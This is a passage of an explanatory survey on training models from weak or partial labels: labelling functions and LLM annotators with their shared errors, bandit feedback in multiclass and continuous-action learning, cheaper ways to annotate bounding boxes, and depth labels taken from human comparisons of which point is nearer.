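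Functions are also easier to adapt than a stored table of labels. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English and ran existing English functions on them. Matching the result by hand took more than 1,000 labels in each language.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can label text from a plain description of the classes, without rules about particular words. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) used prompts as labelling functions and combined their answers like the votes of any other labelling functions. According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT labelled text about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at a thirtieth of the cost.

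Language models can now replace human labellers for some training sets. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model matched or slightly beat those trained on the same number of human labels, while those trained on labels from Qwen did slightly worse. A larger set of 24,774 labels from the language models cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels. With the larger set of GPT labels, three of the four classifiers beat their human-trained versions, and the fourth did better with human labels.

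Even cheap labels become expensive when there are enough inputs. *LittleLearner* (2026) selects text suitable for elementary school pupils from FineWeb-Edu, a huge collection of educational web pages. It estimates that labelling the whole collection with Gemini Flash, a low-cost Google model, would cost about $46 million. It instead uses a language model to label a subset and trains smaller classifiers to label the rest, which is Snorkel's last step with a different source of labels. Other work automates the writing of labelling functions, as in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026).

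### When the votes share an error

Label models treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so they can go badly wrong when functions make the same mistakes. If three independent functions, each 70% accurate, all vote yes, the chance of yes is 93%. If they are copies of one rule, it is 70%. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A label model that assumes independence rates the copies 100% accurate and the good functions 50% accurate. This is because independent functions would agree constantly only if they were always right, and the good functions agree with the copies half the time.

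People often write overlapping functions without meaning to, such as two searches for similar phrases. Snorkel can look for pairs that agree unusually often and allow for the overlap. Writing functions that use different kinds of evidence also helps. On the chemical task, the score was 42.3 with text patterns alone, 44.3 after adding the database, and 45.3 after then adding rules about document structure.

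Language models share many errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so using better models doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent.

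*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. Reweighting the votes cannot correct these items, because no model voted for the correct class.

When the models disagree, a better label model can help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that a label model that assumes judges err independently can give the wrong class a probability close to 1, even with each judge's exact accuracy. The paper's alternative also estimates how pairs of judges vote together, and it beat the older methods on three real datasets. *CARE* (2026) instead allows for hidden factors,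 other than the true label, that influence several judges at once.

Some errors that models share show up as contradictions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave pairs of models opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, there is no contradiction, so their answers look the same as correct ones. In these tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the contradictions alone could show only that at least 11% were.

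Choosing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. In one set of tests, which used verdicts read from the models' internal activations, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. People therefore still need to label some items by hand, if only to measure these shared errors.

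### Naming an output and scoring one

The function that looks for "causes" takes an input and returns a class, which fills a whole row of the table. Other labelling functions take an input and a proposed output and judge that output, which fills one cell. The difference hardly matters with two classes, and even with 77 a program can score every class and pick the best. Free text has too many possible outputs to score them all, so a function that recognises a good answer may be of little help in finding one.

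Snorkel's chemical task avoids this difficulty by splitting the problem into yes-or-no questions. The goal is to list every causal link in a document, and many different lists are possible. But a sentence mentions only a few chemicals and diseases, so a program can list every chemical-disease pair, and each pair needs only a yes or no label.

A database query is harder to break up in this way. *SALUS* (2026) uses labelling functions to audit collections of questions paired with queries in SQL, a standard database language. The functions vote on whether each query correctly answers its question, using evidence such as the results the query returns. A label model then combines their votes into a probability, as in Snorkel. Like the programs that check mathematical answers, these functions only judge answers, so somebody still has to write a correct query to replace each one they reject.

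## Online advertising: learning only whether the chosen answer was right

A search engine that places one advertisement beside each query learns only whether the user clicks on it. If the user ignores the ad, the search engine doesn't learn which ad would have worked better. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) treats this as a classification task. The input is the query and anything the search engine knows about the user, and the classes are the k available ads. The learner finds out only whether the ad it chose was right.

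A learner gets far more information from a click than from an ignored ad. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 ads suits each query. A click then identifies the right ad and rules out the other 999, just as a label would, while an ignored ad rules out only itself and leaves 999 candidates. Early in training, users ignore most of the ads the learner chooses, so this is when it gets the least information from each choice.

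Real users may like several ads or none. If the page displays several ads at once, a click shows which one the user preferred, but the others may have been acceptable too.

### How the Banditron explores

Kakade and colleagues based their algorithm, the Banditron, on the Perceptron, a learning algorithm from 1958. The Perceptron describes each input as a list of numbers, x, which might record the words in the query. It keeps a list of weights for each ad, one weight for each number in x. To score an ad, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. It predicts the ad with the highest score. It changes the weights only after a wrong prediction, when it adds x to the correct ad's weights and subtracts x from the predicted ad's weights. For similar queries, this raises the correct ad's score and lowers the score of the ad it wrongly predicted.

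When a user ignores the ad, right-or-wrong feedback allows only half of this update, because it shows which ad's weights to lower but not which to raise. When a user clicks on the highest-scoring ad, the Perceptron makes no change. A Perceptron that always showed its highest-scoring ad would therefore never get the feedback it needs to raise another ad's weights.

The Banditron addresses this by picking an ad at random from all k with a small probability γ, and otherwise showing the ad it scores highest. If a user clicks on a randomly chosen ad, the learner has the correct label. These clicks are rare, so the Banditron gives them extra weight by dividing the update by the probability of showing that ad.

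Suppose there are four ads, the learner favours A, the correct ad is C, and γ is 0.2. The random choice shows each ad 5% of the time, so A appears 85% of the time in total. The possible updates are:

| Ad shown | Probability | User's response | Change to A's weights | Change to C's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | Ignores it | −x | 0 |
| B or D | 0.10 | Ignores it | −x | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | Clicks | −x | +20x |
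| **Average** | | | **−x** | **+x** |

On average, the Banditron makes the same change that the Perceptron would make if given the correct label. When the highest-scoring answer is already correct, the Perceptron makes no change, and the Banditron's changes average to zero.

But the individual updates are much more erratic. C's weights stay the same 95% of the time and then jump by 20x. With 1,000 ads and the same γ, the jump would be 5,000x. A larger γ makes the jumps smaller, but more rounds go to random ads.

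Kakade and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 673,768 Reuters news articles in four categories. The Perceptron, which was given every label, misclassified 5.3% of the articles, while the Banditron misclassified 16.3% even with the best γ the researchers tried, 0.05. At that setting, the random choice replaces the favourite in fewer than 4% of rounds, so most of the gap must come from slower learning. The Banditron's error rate was still falling at the end, about as fast as the Perceptron's.

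On artificial data that some set of weights could classify perfectly, a hundred times as many examples cut the Perceptron's error rate about a hundredfold, but the Banditron's only about 13-fold.

Later algorithms have stronger guarantees. When no set of weights is perfect, the Banditron's extra mistakes are guaranteed to grow no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds. *Newtron* lowered this bound to √T, using a somewhat different measure of loss. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds. For data that some set of weights separates cleanly, *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm whose total mistakes stay below a fixed limit however long it runs.

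### What the missing labels cost

Some of these extra mistakes come from the algorithm, but others are unavoidable. A simple method called halving helps to separate the two. It starts with a list of rules that each assign an ad to every query, and assumes that one rule is always right. For each query, the learner shows the ad that the most rules assign. If the user ignores the ad, the learner removes every rule that assigned it.

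With k ads, the most popular ad has at least 1/k of the votes, so each mistake removes at least 1/k of the remaining rules. Kakade and colleagues show that a learner starting with N rules therefore makes at most k ln N mistakes. For ten ads and 1,000 rules, the limit is 69. If the learner saw the labels, it could also remove the rules that named other wrong ads, so each mistake would remove at least half the rules and the limit would be nine.

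The halving algorithm never shows a random ad, so a learner doesn't need to explore at random if it can list the possible rules and one of them is always right. For most real tasks, the list would be far too long to store.

Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared right-or-wrong feedback with being shown the correct answer, for any finite or infinite set of prediction rules. If one rule in the set is perfect, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8k log k, where k is the number of possible answers. If no rule is perfect, the number of extra mistakes it causes grows roughly with √k.

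In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) showed that the logarithm in the first result is unnecessary if the learner may choose at random. The best such learner makes, on average, at most 6k times as many mistakes as the best learner with full labels. On some tasks, even the best learner that doesn't choose at random makes about k log k times as many.

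For any method, there are tasks on which the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k. Suppose the same query arrives repeatedly and one of the k ads is correct. A learner that sees the label makes at most one mistake, while one that sees only clicks tries, on average, (k − 1)/2 wrong ads before it finds the right one.

The proof of the 6k limit starts with a learner that makes at most r mistakes when it sees every label, and runs it on right-or-wrong feedback. The learner runs unchanged until the feedback contradicts its prediction. It then needs the true label, which is unknown, so the proof makes k copies of the learner and gives each a different label. One copy therefore gets the true label. Whenever later feedback contradicts a copy's prediction, the proof splits that copy in the same way. A copy that has always been given the true label makes at most r mistakes, so the splitting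 can stop after r levels, with at most k^r copies.

Next, the proof combines the copies' predictions. Suppose that feedback never contradicts the best of n copies, and that the copies' votes are spread evenly over the k ads. A random guess is right about once in k tries, and each right guess leaves one in k of the remaining copies. Getting down to a single copy therefore takes about log_k n right guesses, or about k log_k n guesses in total. Filmus and colleagues prove that uneven votes don't make the task harder, and that letting feedback contradict the best copy up to r times adds at most 2kr mistakes. With n = k^r copies, log_k n equals r, so the total is at most kr + 2kr = 3kr. The last factor of two arises because the copied learner makes no random choices, and such a learner may make twice as many mistakes with full labels as one that does.

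For ten ads and r = 3, the proof uses 1,000 copies and guarantees at most 90 mistakes. For 1,000 ads and r = 10, it needs 10^30 copies, which is too many to run. The proof establishes how many mistakes are necessary, but it doesn't provide a practical program.

These limits apply when we assume nothing about how the ads resemble one another. If ads with similar features get similar responses, a click on one is evidence about others that the learner has never shown. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, uses a linear structure of this kind to design algorithms whose guarantees do not depend on the number of actions, and reports good results on data sets with millions of actions.

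### When the candidates never run out

*Multiclass Online Learnability under Bandit Feedback* (Raman, Raman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner can learn a class of predictors online from right-or-wrong feedback only if there is a fixed limit on the number of candidate outputs per input. A candidate is an output that at least one predictor in the class gives for that input. Learning the class means that the learner's rate of extra mistakes, compared with the best predictor in the class, approaches zero as the rounds go on.

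The number of candidate answers must be limited, but they can come from an infinite range. If a bank knew that one of 20 formulas always gave a customer's exact profit, each customer would have at most 20 candidate profits. Each mistake would rule out at least one formula, so the bank would make at most 19 mistakes before settling on a reliable one.

A limit on the candidates isn't enough, because some classes are too varied to learn even with full labels. Raman and colleagues show that a class is learnable from right-or-wrong feedback exactly when there is both a limit on the candidates and a limit on how many mistakes a learner with full labels can be forced to make when one predictor in the class is perfect.

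The argument for the first condition needs only one input, presented repeatedly. An opponent fixes the answer in advance, and the learner guesses. Each "no" rules out only one candidate, so if there are infinitely many, infinitely many remain.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 rounds and the opponent draws the answer at random from a million candidates. The chance that any of the 1,000 guesses is right is at most one in a thousand, so the learner will probably be wrong every time. If the learner has a million rounds, the opponent can keep that chance just as low by drawing from a billion candidates. Since the learner does badly on average over the candidates, it must do badly on at least one of them. Raman and colleagues give a lower bound of (T − 1)/2 expected mistakes in T rounds, so the error rate may never fall much below half. With full labels, the learner makes at most one mistake, because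 the first label reveals the answer.

This is a worst-case result about a whole class of predictors, so it doesn't imply that a learner will fail on any particular task. If the answer is a positive whole number, a learner that counts upwards from 1 finds 37 on its 37th guess, but no fixed number of rounds is enough to find every possible answer. A learner that starts with good information about which answers are likely may need very few guesses, and tasks with several correct answers can be easier still.

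Learning only whether an answer was right remains a problem even when similar inputs are known to have similar answers. *Worst-case Error Bounds for Online Learning of Smooth Functions* (Xie, 2025) studies functions whose output changes gradually with the input. With yes-or-no feedback, an opponent can answer "no" to every guess and set the function to a constant far from all of them.

Smoothness helps a great deal if the learner sees the true value after each prediction. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the function's slope is never steeper than 1. Xie cites an earlier proof that a learner can keep the sum of its squared errors after the first prediction to at most 1, however many predictions it makes.

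### Finding a hidden number

A guessing game makes the difference between kinds of feedback concrete. Suppose somebody has chosen 0.37 as a secret number between 0 and 1.

With yes-or-no feedback, the learner might guess 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.4, and get "no" each time. Each "no" rules out only the number guessed. If the secret were a whole number, the learner could eventually find it by counting upwards. But even an endless list of guesses cannot include every real number, so the learner may never find the secret.

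If the feedback is the distance from the guess to the secret, one guess at 0 is enough. The distance is 0.37, so the secret is 0.37. A first guess of 0.5 would be slightly less useful, because a distance of 0.13 leaves both 0.37 and 0.63 as candidates.

If the learner can ask which of two guesses is nearer, it can compare the two ends of the remaining interval and keep the half that contains the secret:

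| Guesses compared | Nearer guess | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.25 and 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Each answer removes half of the remaining candidates, so ten comparisons narrow the interval to a width of 1/1024.

Yes-or-no feedback becomes more useful if near misses count as correct. If a guess within 0.005 is good enough, 100 evenly spaced guesses cover the interval, while seven comparisons achieve the same precision. This tolerance helps much less when the learner must find several numbers at once. For a robot arm with seven joints, covering every combination takes 10^14 guesses, whereas 49 comparisons are enough if the learner can compare guesses for one joint at a time.

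### Scores for continuous actions

The guess at 0 works because the learner uses the fact that the score is an exact distance. In practice, a learner often has a score but no formula for it. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Majzoubi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of choosing a patient's dose of medicine and setting the speed of a data centre's cooling fans. The learner receives information about the situation, chooses a number and gets a score for how well it worked, which may include some random variation.

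A numerical score doesn't help much if it hardly varies. If one action, such as an exact dose, scores 1 and every other action scores 0, the score carries no more information than a yes or a no. Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack, because finding a rare good action means trying almost all the others. The search becomes manageable if nearby actions have similar scores. For example, if actions lie between 0 and 1 and moving an action by 0.01 never changes its score by more than 0.01, the best of 100 evenly spaced actions is nearly as good as the best action overall.

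*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) proposed smoothing, which replaces each action with a random choice from the actions around it. The learner then looks for a good interval of actions instead of the single best action. Narrower intervals can get closer to the best action, but finding a good one takes more trials.

Zhu and Mineiro compare the learner with the best strategy that spreads its choices over at least a fraction h of all actions. Over T rounds, the learner's total extra loss relative to that strategy grows roughly with √(T/h). With h = 0.01, learning is about as hard as choosing among 100 separate actions, even though the number of actions is infinite. Matching this strategy is easier than matching the best single action. If one rare action is much better than the rest, a strategy that spreads its choices over 1% of all actions will almost never pick it, so the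 guarantee doesn't help the learner find it.

If the loss changes gradually, this easier target is close to the original one. If moving an action by some distance never changes the loss by more than that distance, an interval of width h containing the best action has an average loss at most h above the minimum. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total extra loss over T rounds, compared with the best action, is at most √(T/h) + hT. For a million rounds and h = 0.01, each term is 10,000, so the extra loss averages about 0.02 per round.

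Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm trains a regression model to predict the loss of any action in any situation. In each round, it finds the action with the lowest predicted loss and also draws one at random. It takes the random action with probability 1/(1 + c × gap), where the gap is the difference between their predicted losses and c is a setting, and otherwise takes the action with the lowest predicted loss. With c = 100, if the random action's predicted loss is 0.01 higher, the algorithm takes it half the time. If it is 0.5 higher, the algorithm takes it only about 2% of the time. Unlike the Banditron, which explores all classes equally, this algorithm mostly explores actions with predicted losses close to the lowest.

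### Regression with the targets hidden

Both teams tested their methods on ordinary regression data sets by hiding the targets from the learner. They scaled each target y to lie between 0 and 1. The learner chose a number a and received only the loss |a − y|.

Majzoubi and colleagues used five data sets from OpenML, a public repository, and one artificial data set. Their algorithm, CATS, sends each input through a tree of classifiers, each of which picks one half of the remaining range of actions. It then takes a random action near the end point of that path or, 5% of the time, from the whole range. Each observed loss is evidence about every interval that contains the action. Like the Banditron, CATS divides the loss by the probability of the chosen action to correct for not observing the losses of actions it did not take.

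CATS performed about as well as a much slower method that treated the range as a list of separate actions. On most of the data sets, it beat a fast method that did not share evidence between neighbouring actions.

Zhu and Mineiro then compared a simple linear version of their algorithm with CATS on five data sets. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the target's range, taken from the middle of each reported interval:

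| Data set | CATS | Zhu and Mineiro |
|---|---|---|
| Cpu | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Fri | 18.5% | 16.2% |
| Price | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Wis | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| Zur | 2.5% | 2.4% |

These errors are small enough to show that a learner can do useful regression without seeing the targets. But neither team trained the same predictors with the targets visible, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by hiding them. Both teams also chose the best settings for each data set after seeing the results, which a learner in real use could not do.

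The tests were also fairly easy, because the distance |a − y| nearly reveals the target. Zhu and Mineiro's model assumed that the loss rises on both sides of a single best action. That assumption holds for a distance, which may explain part of the improvement over CATS. The relationship between a medicine's dose and its benefit could be more complicated.

Majzoubi and colleagues also reused the feedback. Unlike ImageNet's labels, a stored loss applies only to the action the learner took, so they recorded the probability of each choice along with its loss. This let them estimate how other policies would have done. They collected one such log with coarse settings that divided the range into only four actions. New policies trained on this log with finer settings had far smaller errors on separate test data.

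Learning from scores becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows. Akhavan, Lounici and colleagues (2025), in *A conversion theorem and minimax optimality for continuum contextual bandits*, study losses that change gradually with both the situation and the action. Unlike Zhu and Mineiro, they do not assume that the designer has supplied a set of models containing the correct one. If p numbers describe the situation and d numbers describe the action, the lowest achievable extra loss per round over T rounds shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p + d + 2)). Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds when p and d are both 1, and 65,536 times as many when both are 7.

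Learning is much easier when the loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that it never curves downwards as the action changes. The exponent in the number of rounds needed then no longer depends on the number of dimensions in the action. With seven numbers describing the situation, halving the extra loss takes about 512 times as many rounds. But Akhavan and colleagues show that if the loss can jump when the situation changes slightly, even an unlimited number of rounds may not be enough.

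## Object boxes and depth in images: labelling continuous outputs

Programs that find objects in photographs usually mark each object with a box, an upright rectangle that fits tightly around it. A box can be described by four real numbers, such as the positions of its left, right, top and bottom edges. Even if the edges must fall on whole pixels, a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has about 8.8 billion possible boxes. As with the bank's profit forecast, a formula can score all of them against one correct label.

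### Scoring every box against one

The usual formula is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels, and a program's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the program's box is 40 pixels too far, the boxes share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, and the IoU falls to about 0.43.

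Under a common rule, a box is correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. For the 100-pixel box, this allows a sideways error of up to 33 pixels. The allowed error is smaller for smaller objects. If the correct box is 40 pixels wide, a 20-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.33, which is below the threshold.

Like squared error, IoU includes a choice about which mistakes matter. A box that covers only the left half of the correct box scores 0.5, and so does a box that contains all of it but is twice as wide. For a car that has to avoid pedestrians, the oversized box is probably much less dangerous.

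### Drawing boxes

Crowd workers took a median of 25.5 seconds to draw a box for ImageNet, and other workers took 9 seconds to check it, according to *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2017). Workers spent much of the drawing time on the corners. The corners of a tight box usually lie outside the object, so workers had to guess where to put them and then adjust the edges.

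Papadopoulos and colleagues instead asked workers to click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. These four clicks determine the box and took 7 seconds in total. The researchers tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of about 10,000 photographs with 20 classes of object. Detectors (programs that find objects) were equally accurate whether they learned from the clicked boxes or the original ones. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) reports a similar time of 7.4 seconds per box for Open Images, a much larger collection.

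Even careful labels differ slightly. The experts' original boxes had an average IoU of 0.88 with boxes fitted to experts' outlines of the same objects, and the clicked boxes matched the outlines equally well. Moving each edge of a box by four pixels produces about the same IoU, so these labels can't reliably distinguish a perfect box from one that is a few pixels off.

### Accepting or rejecting boxes

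In an earlier experiment, described in *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016), people checked boxes instead of drawing them. The experiment started with photographs whose labels gave the classes present but not their locations. From these labels, a learning algorithm proposed an initial box for each class in each image, and annotators answered yes or no to each one. An object detector then learned from the accepted boxes and proposed new ones for the remaining images, and the cycle repeated.

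Each answer took 1.6 seconds on average. Labelling 3,550 images took 5.8 hours, compared with an estimated 33 to 53 hours for drawing the boxes in the traditional way. The resulting detector scored 45% on mean average precision, a measure that falls with missed objects and false alarms. A detector trained on drawn boxes scored 51%. In 5.8 hours, however, annotators would have drawn far fewer boxes, and a detector trained on those would have scored 30% to 33%.

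In another version, annotators also said what was wrong with each rejected box, for example that it contained only part of the object. In simulations, this extra information reduced the number of questions needed to locate objects. But real annotators took 2.4 seconds per answer, and the total time rose to 7.7 hours for a detector of the same accuracy.

The time advantage of yes-or-no answers shrank once drawing became faster. The 2017 comparison, which used a larger set of images and a stronger network, gives these figures:

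| Method | Seconds per object | Boxes with IoU above 0.5 | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional drawing | 34.5 | Used as the reference | 66% |
| Four clicks | 7.0 | 97% | 66% |
| Yes or no | 4.5 | 81% | 58% |

Saving 2.5 seconds per object hardly seems worth that loss of accuracy, unless the proposed boxes are already very good.

### Why a tolerance helps

Right-or-wrong feedback can fail completely on continuous outputs, but it is usable when near misses count as correct, as in the hidden-number game. Here, annotators were told to accept any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. So if a box 100 pixels wide can move only sideways within a strip 1,000 pixels wide, 14 evenly spaced guesses are enough to guarantee a "yes".

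A "no" also becomes more informative, because if the annotator is right to reject a box, the correct box must have an IoU below 0.5 with it. The program can therefore discard every candidate whose IoU with the rejected box is above 0.5.

This can also remove good candidates, though never the correct box itself. Suppose the annotator rejects a proposed box 40 pixels to the left of the correct one. A box only 10 pixels to the left would have been acceptable, since its IoU with the correct box is 0.82. But the program discards it because its IoU with the rejected box is 0.54.

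Papadopoulos and colleagues measured the benefit with simulated annotators who made no mistakes. When the program used the answers only to retrain the detector, it located 82% of the objects after about four questions per image. When it also discarded the neighbours of rejected boxes, it reached 82% with at most two questions per image and eventually located 95%.

Real annotators gave a wrong "yes" 14.8% of the time and a wrong "no" 8.5% of the time, mostly on boxes with an IoU close to 0.5. These mistakes did little harm to the final detector, presumably because a box just below the threshold is nearly as useful for training as one just above it.

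### Boxes proposed by models

Many current projects have people check and correct boxes drawn by a model. In *BMD-45* (2026), a collection of traffic-camera images, volunteers confirmed the proposed boxes around vehicles, adjusted loose ones, added missing ones and deleted false ones. On average, 5.2 people labelled each image.

Models can do much of the checking too. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta made the training data for a model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". An outline also gives a box, since its outermost points are the four extreme points. One model suggests phrases for an image and another draws the outlines. A first check accepts or rejects each outline, and a second determines whether any matching objects are missing. If any are, a person adds them.

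The second check is necessary because accepting one outline does not show whether other objects in the image still need labels. Older data also had missing objects. When Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 50 clicked boxes that barely overlapped the original PASCAL boxes, 62% were correct boxes around objects that the original labels had left out.

At first, people did all the checking. Carion and colleagues then trained language models on the human answers to make the same checks. They compared the models with individual people, counting the majority answer of several people as correct. On the first check, the models were right 77.7% of the time and an individual person 75%. On the second, the models were right 81.1% of the time and an individual person 81.8%.

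The researchers timed several ways of labelling pictures of food and drink:

| Who does the work | Seconds of human time per phrase |
|---|---|
| A person draws every outline | 90 |
| A model draws, people check and correct | 50 |
| A model draws, models check, people correct | 23 |

Most of the saving came from phrases for things that weren't in the picture, which made up 88.5% of the data. For these, human time fell from 71 seconds to 6. When the object was present, human time fell only from 236 seconds to 152.

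Carion and colleagues also tried leaving people out of the labelling for this subject. With enough images, a model trained on the resulting labels did as well as one trained on labels that people had checked and corrected. But this worked well only when the training data also included human-checked labels for other subjects.

*Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) estimates that fully automatic labelling takes about 1/5,000 of the time of human labelling and costs about 1/100,000 as much as an annotation service. A compromise is to have people judge only some of the automatically drawn boxes. In *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026), the model Grounding DINO draws the boxes, and an algorithm extends people's judgements of a sample to the rest.

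### Which point is nearer?

Depth is harder to label. A depth map gives the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel, so a small image of 320 by 240 pixels needs 76,800 numbers. People can draw a good box, but they are poor at judging distances in metres. The photograph may also not contain enough information to determine the distance. *Single-Image Depth Perception in the Wild* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a tree behind a house, which could be a large tree far away or a smaller one closer by.

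Sensors can measure depth, but the datasets available in 2016 mostly covered rooms, roads and one university campus. To label more varied photographs, Chen and colleagues showed crowd workers two marked points in an image and asked which was nearer. Workers took a median of 3.4 to 3.8 seconds to answer. Two workers saw each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which both gave the same definite answer. They obtained about 500,000 comparisons from 1.24 million images. On test images with known answers, fewer than 1% of the comparisons kept this way were wrong.

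The researchers asked about only one pair of points in nearly every image, because a comparison from a new photograph usually adds more information than another from the same one. In randomly chosen pairs, the lower point was nearer 85.8% of the time, so a program could do well by always choosing the lower point. For about half of the images, they therefore chose points at the same height and equally far from the centre.

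Their network predicts a depth for every pixel, but the loss depends only on the two marked points. Let d be the gap between the two predicted depths, positive if the order is right and negative if it is wrong. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.13 for a gap of 2 in the right order, 0.69 for no gap, and 2.13 for a gap of 2 in the wrong order. Across hundreds of thousands of photographs, the pairs cover enough kinds of scene for the network to learn to predict depth at unmarked pixels too.

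Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 74,000 photographs and counted how often the predicted order disagreed with people's answers:

| Source of the predictions | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the lower point | 31.4% |
| Network trained on indoor sensor data | 31.3% |
| Network trained on human comparisons | 22.1% |
| Network trained on both | 14.4% |

An existing network trained on indoor depths in metres disagreed 25.7% of the time. Human comparisons therefore helped most when the network had already been trained on sensor data.

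### What order leaves open

Suppose three objects are 2, 3 and 10 metres away. A network that predicts 4, 6 and 20 metres gets the order right but the scale wrong. One that predicts 2, 9 and 10 metres also gets the order right, but it puts the middle object too close to the far one. Asking people which object is closer in every possible pair wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the answers depend only on the order. In the hidden-number game, comparisons could locate the number because each guess was compared with the number itself. Here, people compare two parts of the scene with each other, and neither has a known distance.

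The loss doesn't determine the scale either, because it keeps falling as the gap in the right direction grows.

Tests by Chen and colleagues on indoor photographs with measured depths show this effect. The outputs of the network trained on comparisons had no scale, so the researchers first adjusted them to have the average and spread typical of the training depths. The root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) was then 1.10 metres, compared with 0.74 metres for the same network trained on the measured depths. Training on comparisons was better for predicting order, with 28.3% disagreement compared with 34.0% for the best rival trained on metres.

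*Surface Normals in the Wild* (2017) proposes asking people which way a surface faces, which supplies some of the information missing from depth order. Depth order alone can't distinguish a flat floor from a curved one if both recede from the camera.

### Where depth labels come from now

Many current depth models learn from computer-generated scenes, where the program that draws the picture can also record the exact distance at every pixel. *PXDepth* (2026) uses only such scenes. *EfficientDepth* (2025) warns that models trained this way may do poorly on real photographs, so it adds photographs whose depth labels come from another model. It uses the human comparisons from Chen and colleagues only for testing.

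Another approach combines model predictions with sensor readings. The readings are often noisy or missing, especially at object edges and on shiny surfaces, but they give distances in metres. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) trains a first model on synthetic scenes, uses it to produce a detailed depth map of each real scene, and fits the map to the available measurements. *OptiGeo* (2026) does much the same for scenes that depth sensors measure poorly.

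*Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* (2026) uses a particularly simple fit, which matches the 10th and 90th percentiles of the model's depths to those of the sensor's. If these are 0.2 and 0.8 for the model and 1.5 and 4.5 metres for the sensor, multiplying the model's values by 5 and adding 0.5 converts them to metres, so 0.5 becomes 3 metres. Matching two points is enough only if the model's map is correct apart from its scale and offset. If only the order of its depths is right, the map could still be badly distorted between those points.

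These automatic labels need checking too. *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025) labels pairs of images taken side by side, then compares the labels with the output of a second model that is given only one image from each pair. It removes labels where the two differ on which way a surface faces. As with Snorkel's votes, this can't catch errors that both models share.

Some errors come from how people run the labelling model. *GTR* (2026) uses Depth Anything 3 to label depth in ImageNet photographs. The standard software treats images processed together as views of the same scene. Processing unrelated photographs together changed the depths by a median of 68% to 233%, compared with processing each one alone.

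### The loss function decides which answer is best

Near the edge of an object, a network may be unable to distinguish whether a pixel belongs to the object or the background. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between three training images, but their depth labels for one such pixel are 1, 2 and 9 metres. It must output the same depth for that pixel in all three images.

Besides squared and absolute error, a common choice is quantile loss, which charges different rates for predictions that are too high and too low, like the cautious bank's loss. The 0.9-quantile loss charges 0.1 for each metre too high and 0.9 for each metre too low. The totals over the three labels are:

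| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | 0.9-quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 50 | **8** | 6.4 |
| 4 metres | **38** | 10 | 5.0 |
| 9 metres | 113 | 15 | **1.5** |

As before, squared error is lowest at the mean, here 4 metres, although none of the labels is close to it, and absolute error is lowest at the median, 2 metres. The 0.9-quantile loss is lowest at 9 metres, because each metre the prediction rises from 2 towards 9 adds a total of 0.2 to the loss for the two lower labels and takes 0.9 off the loss for the highest.

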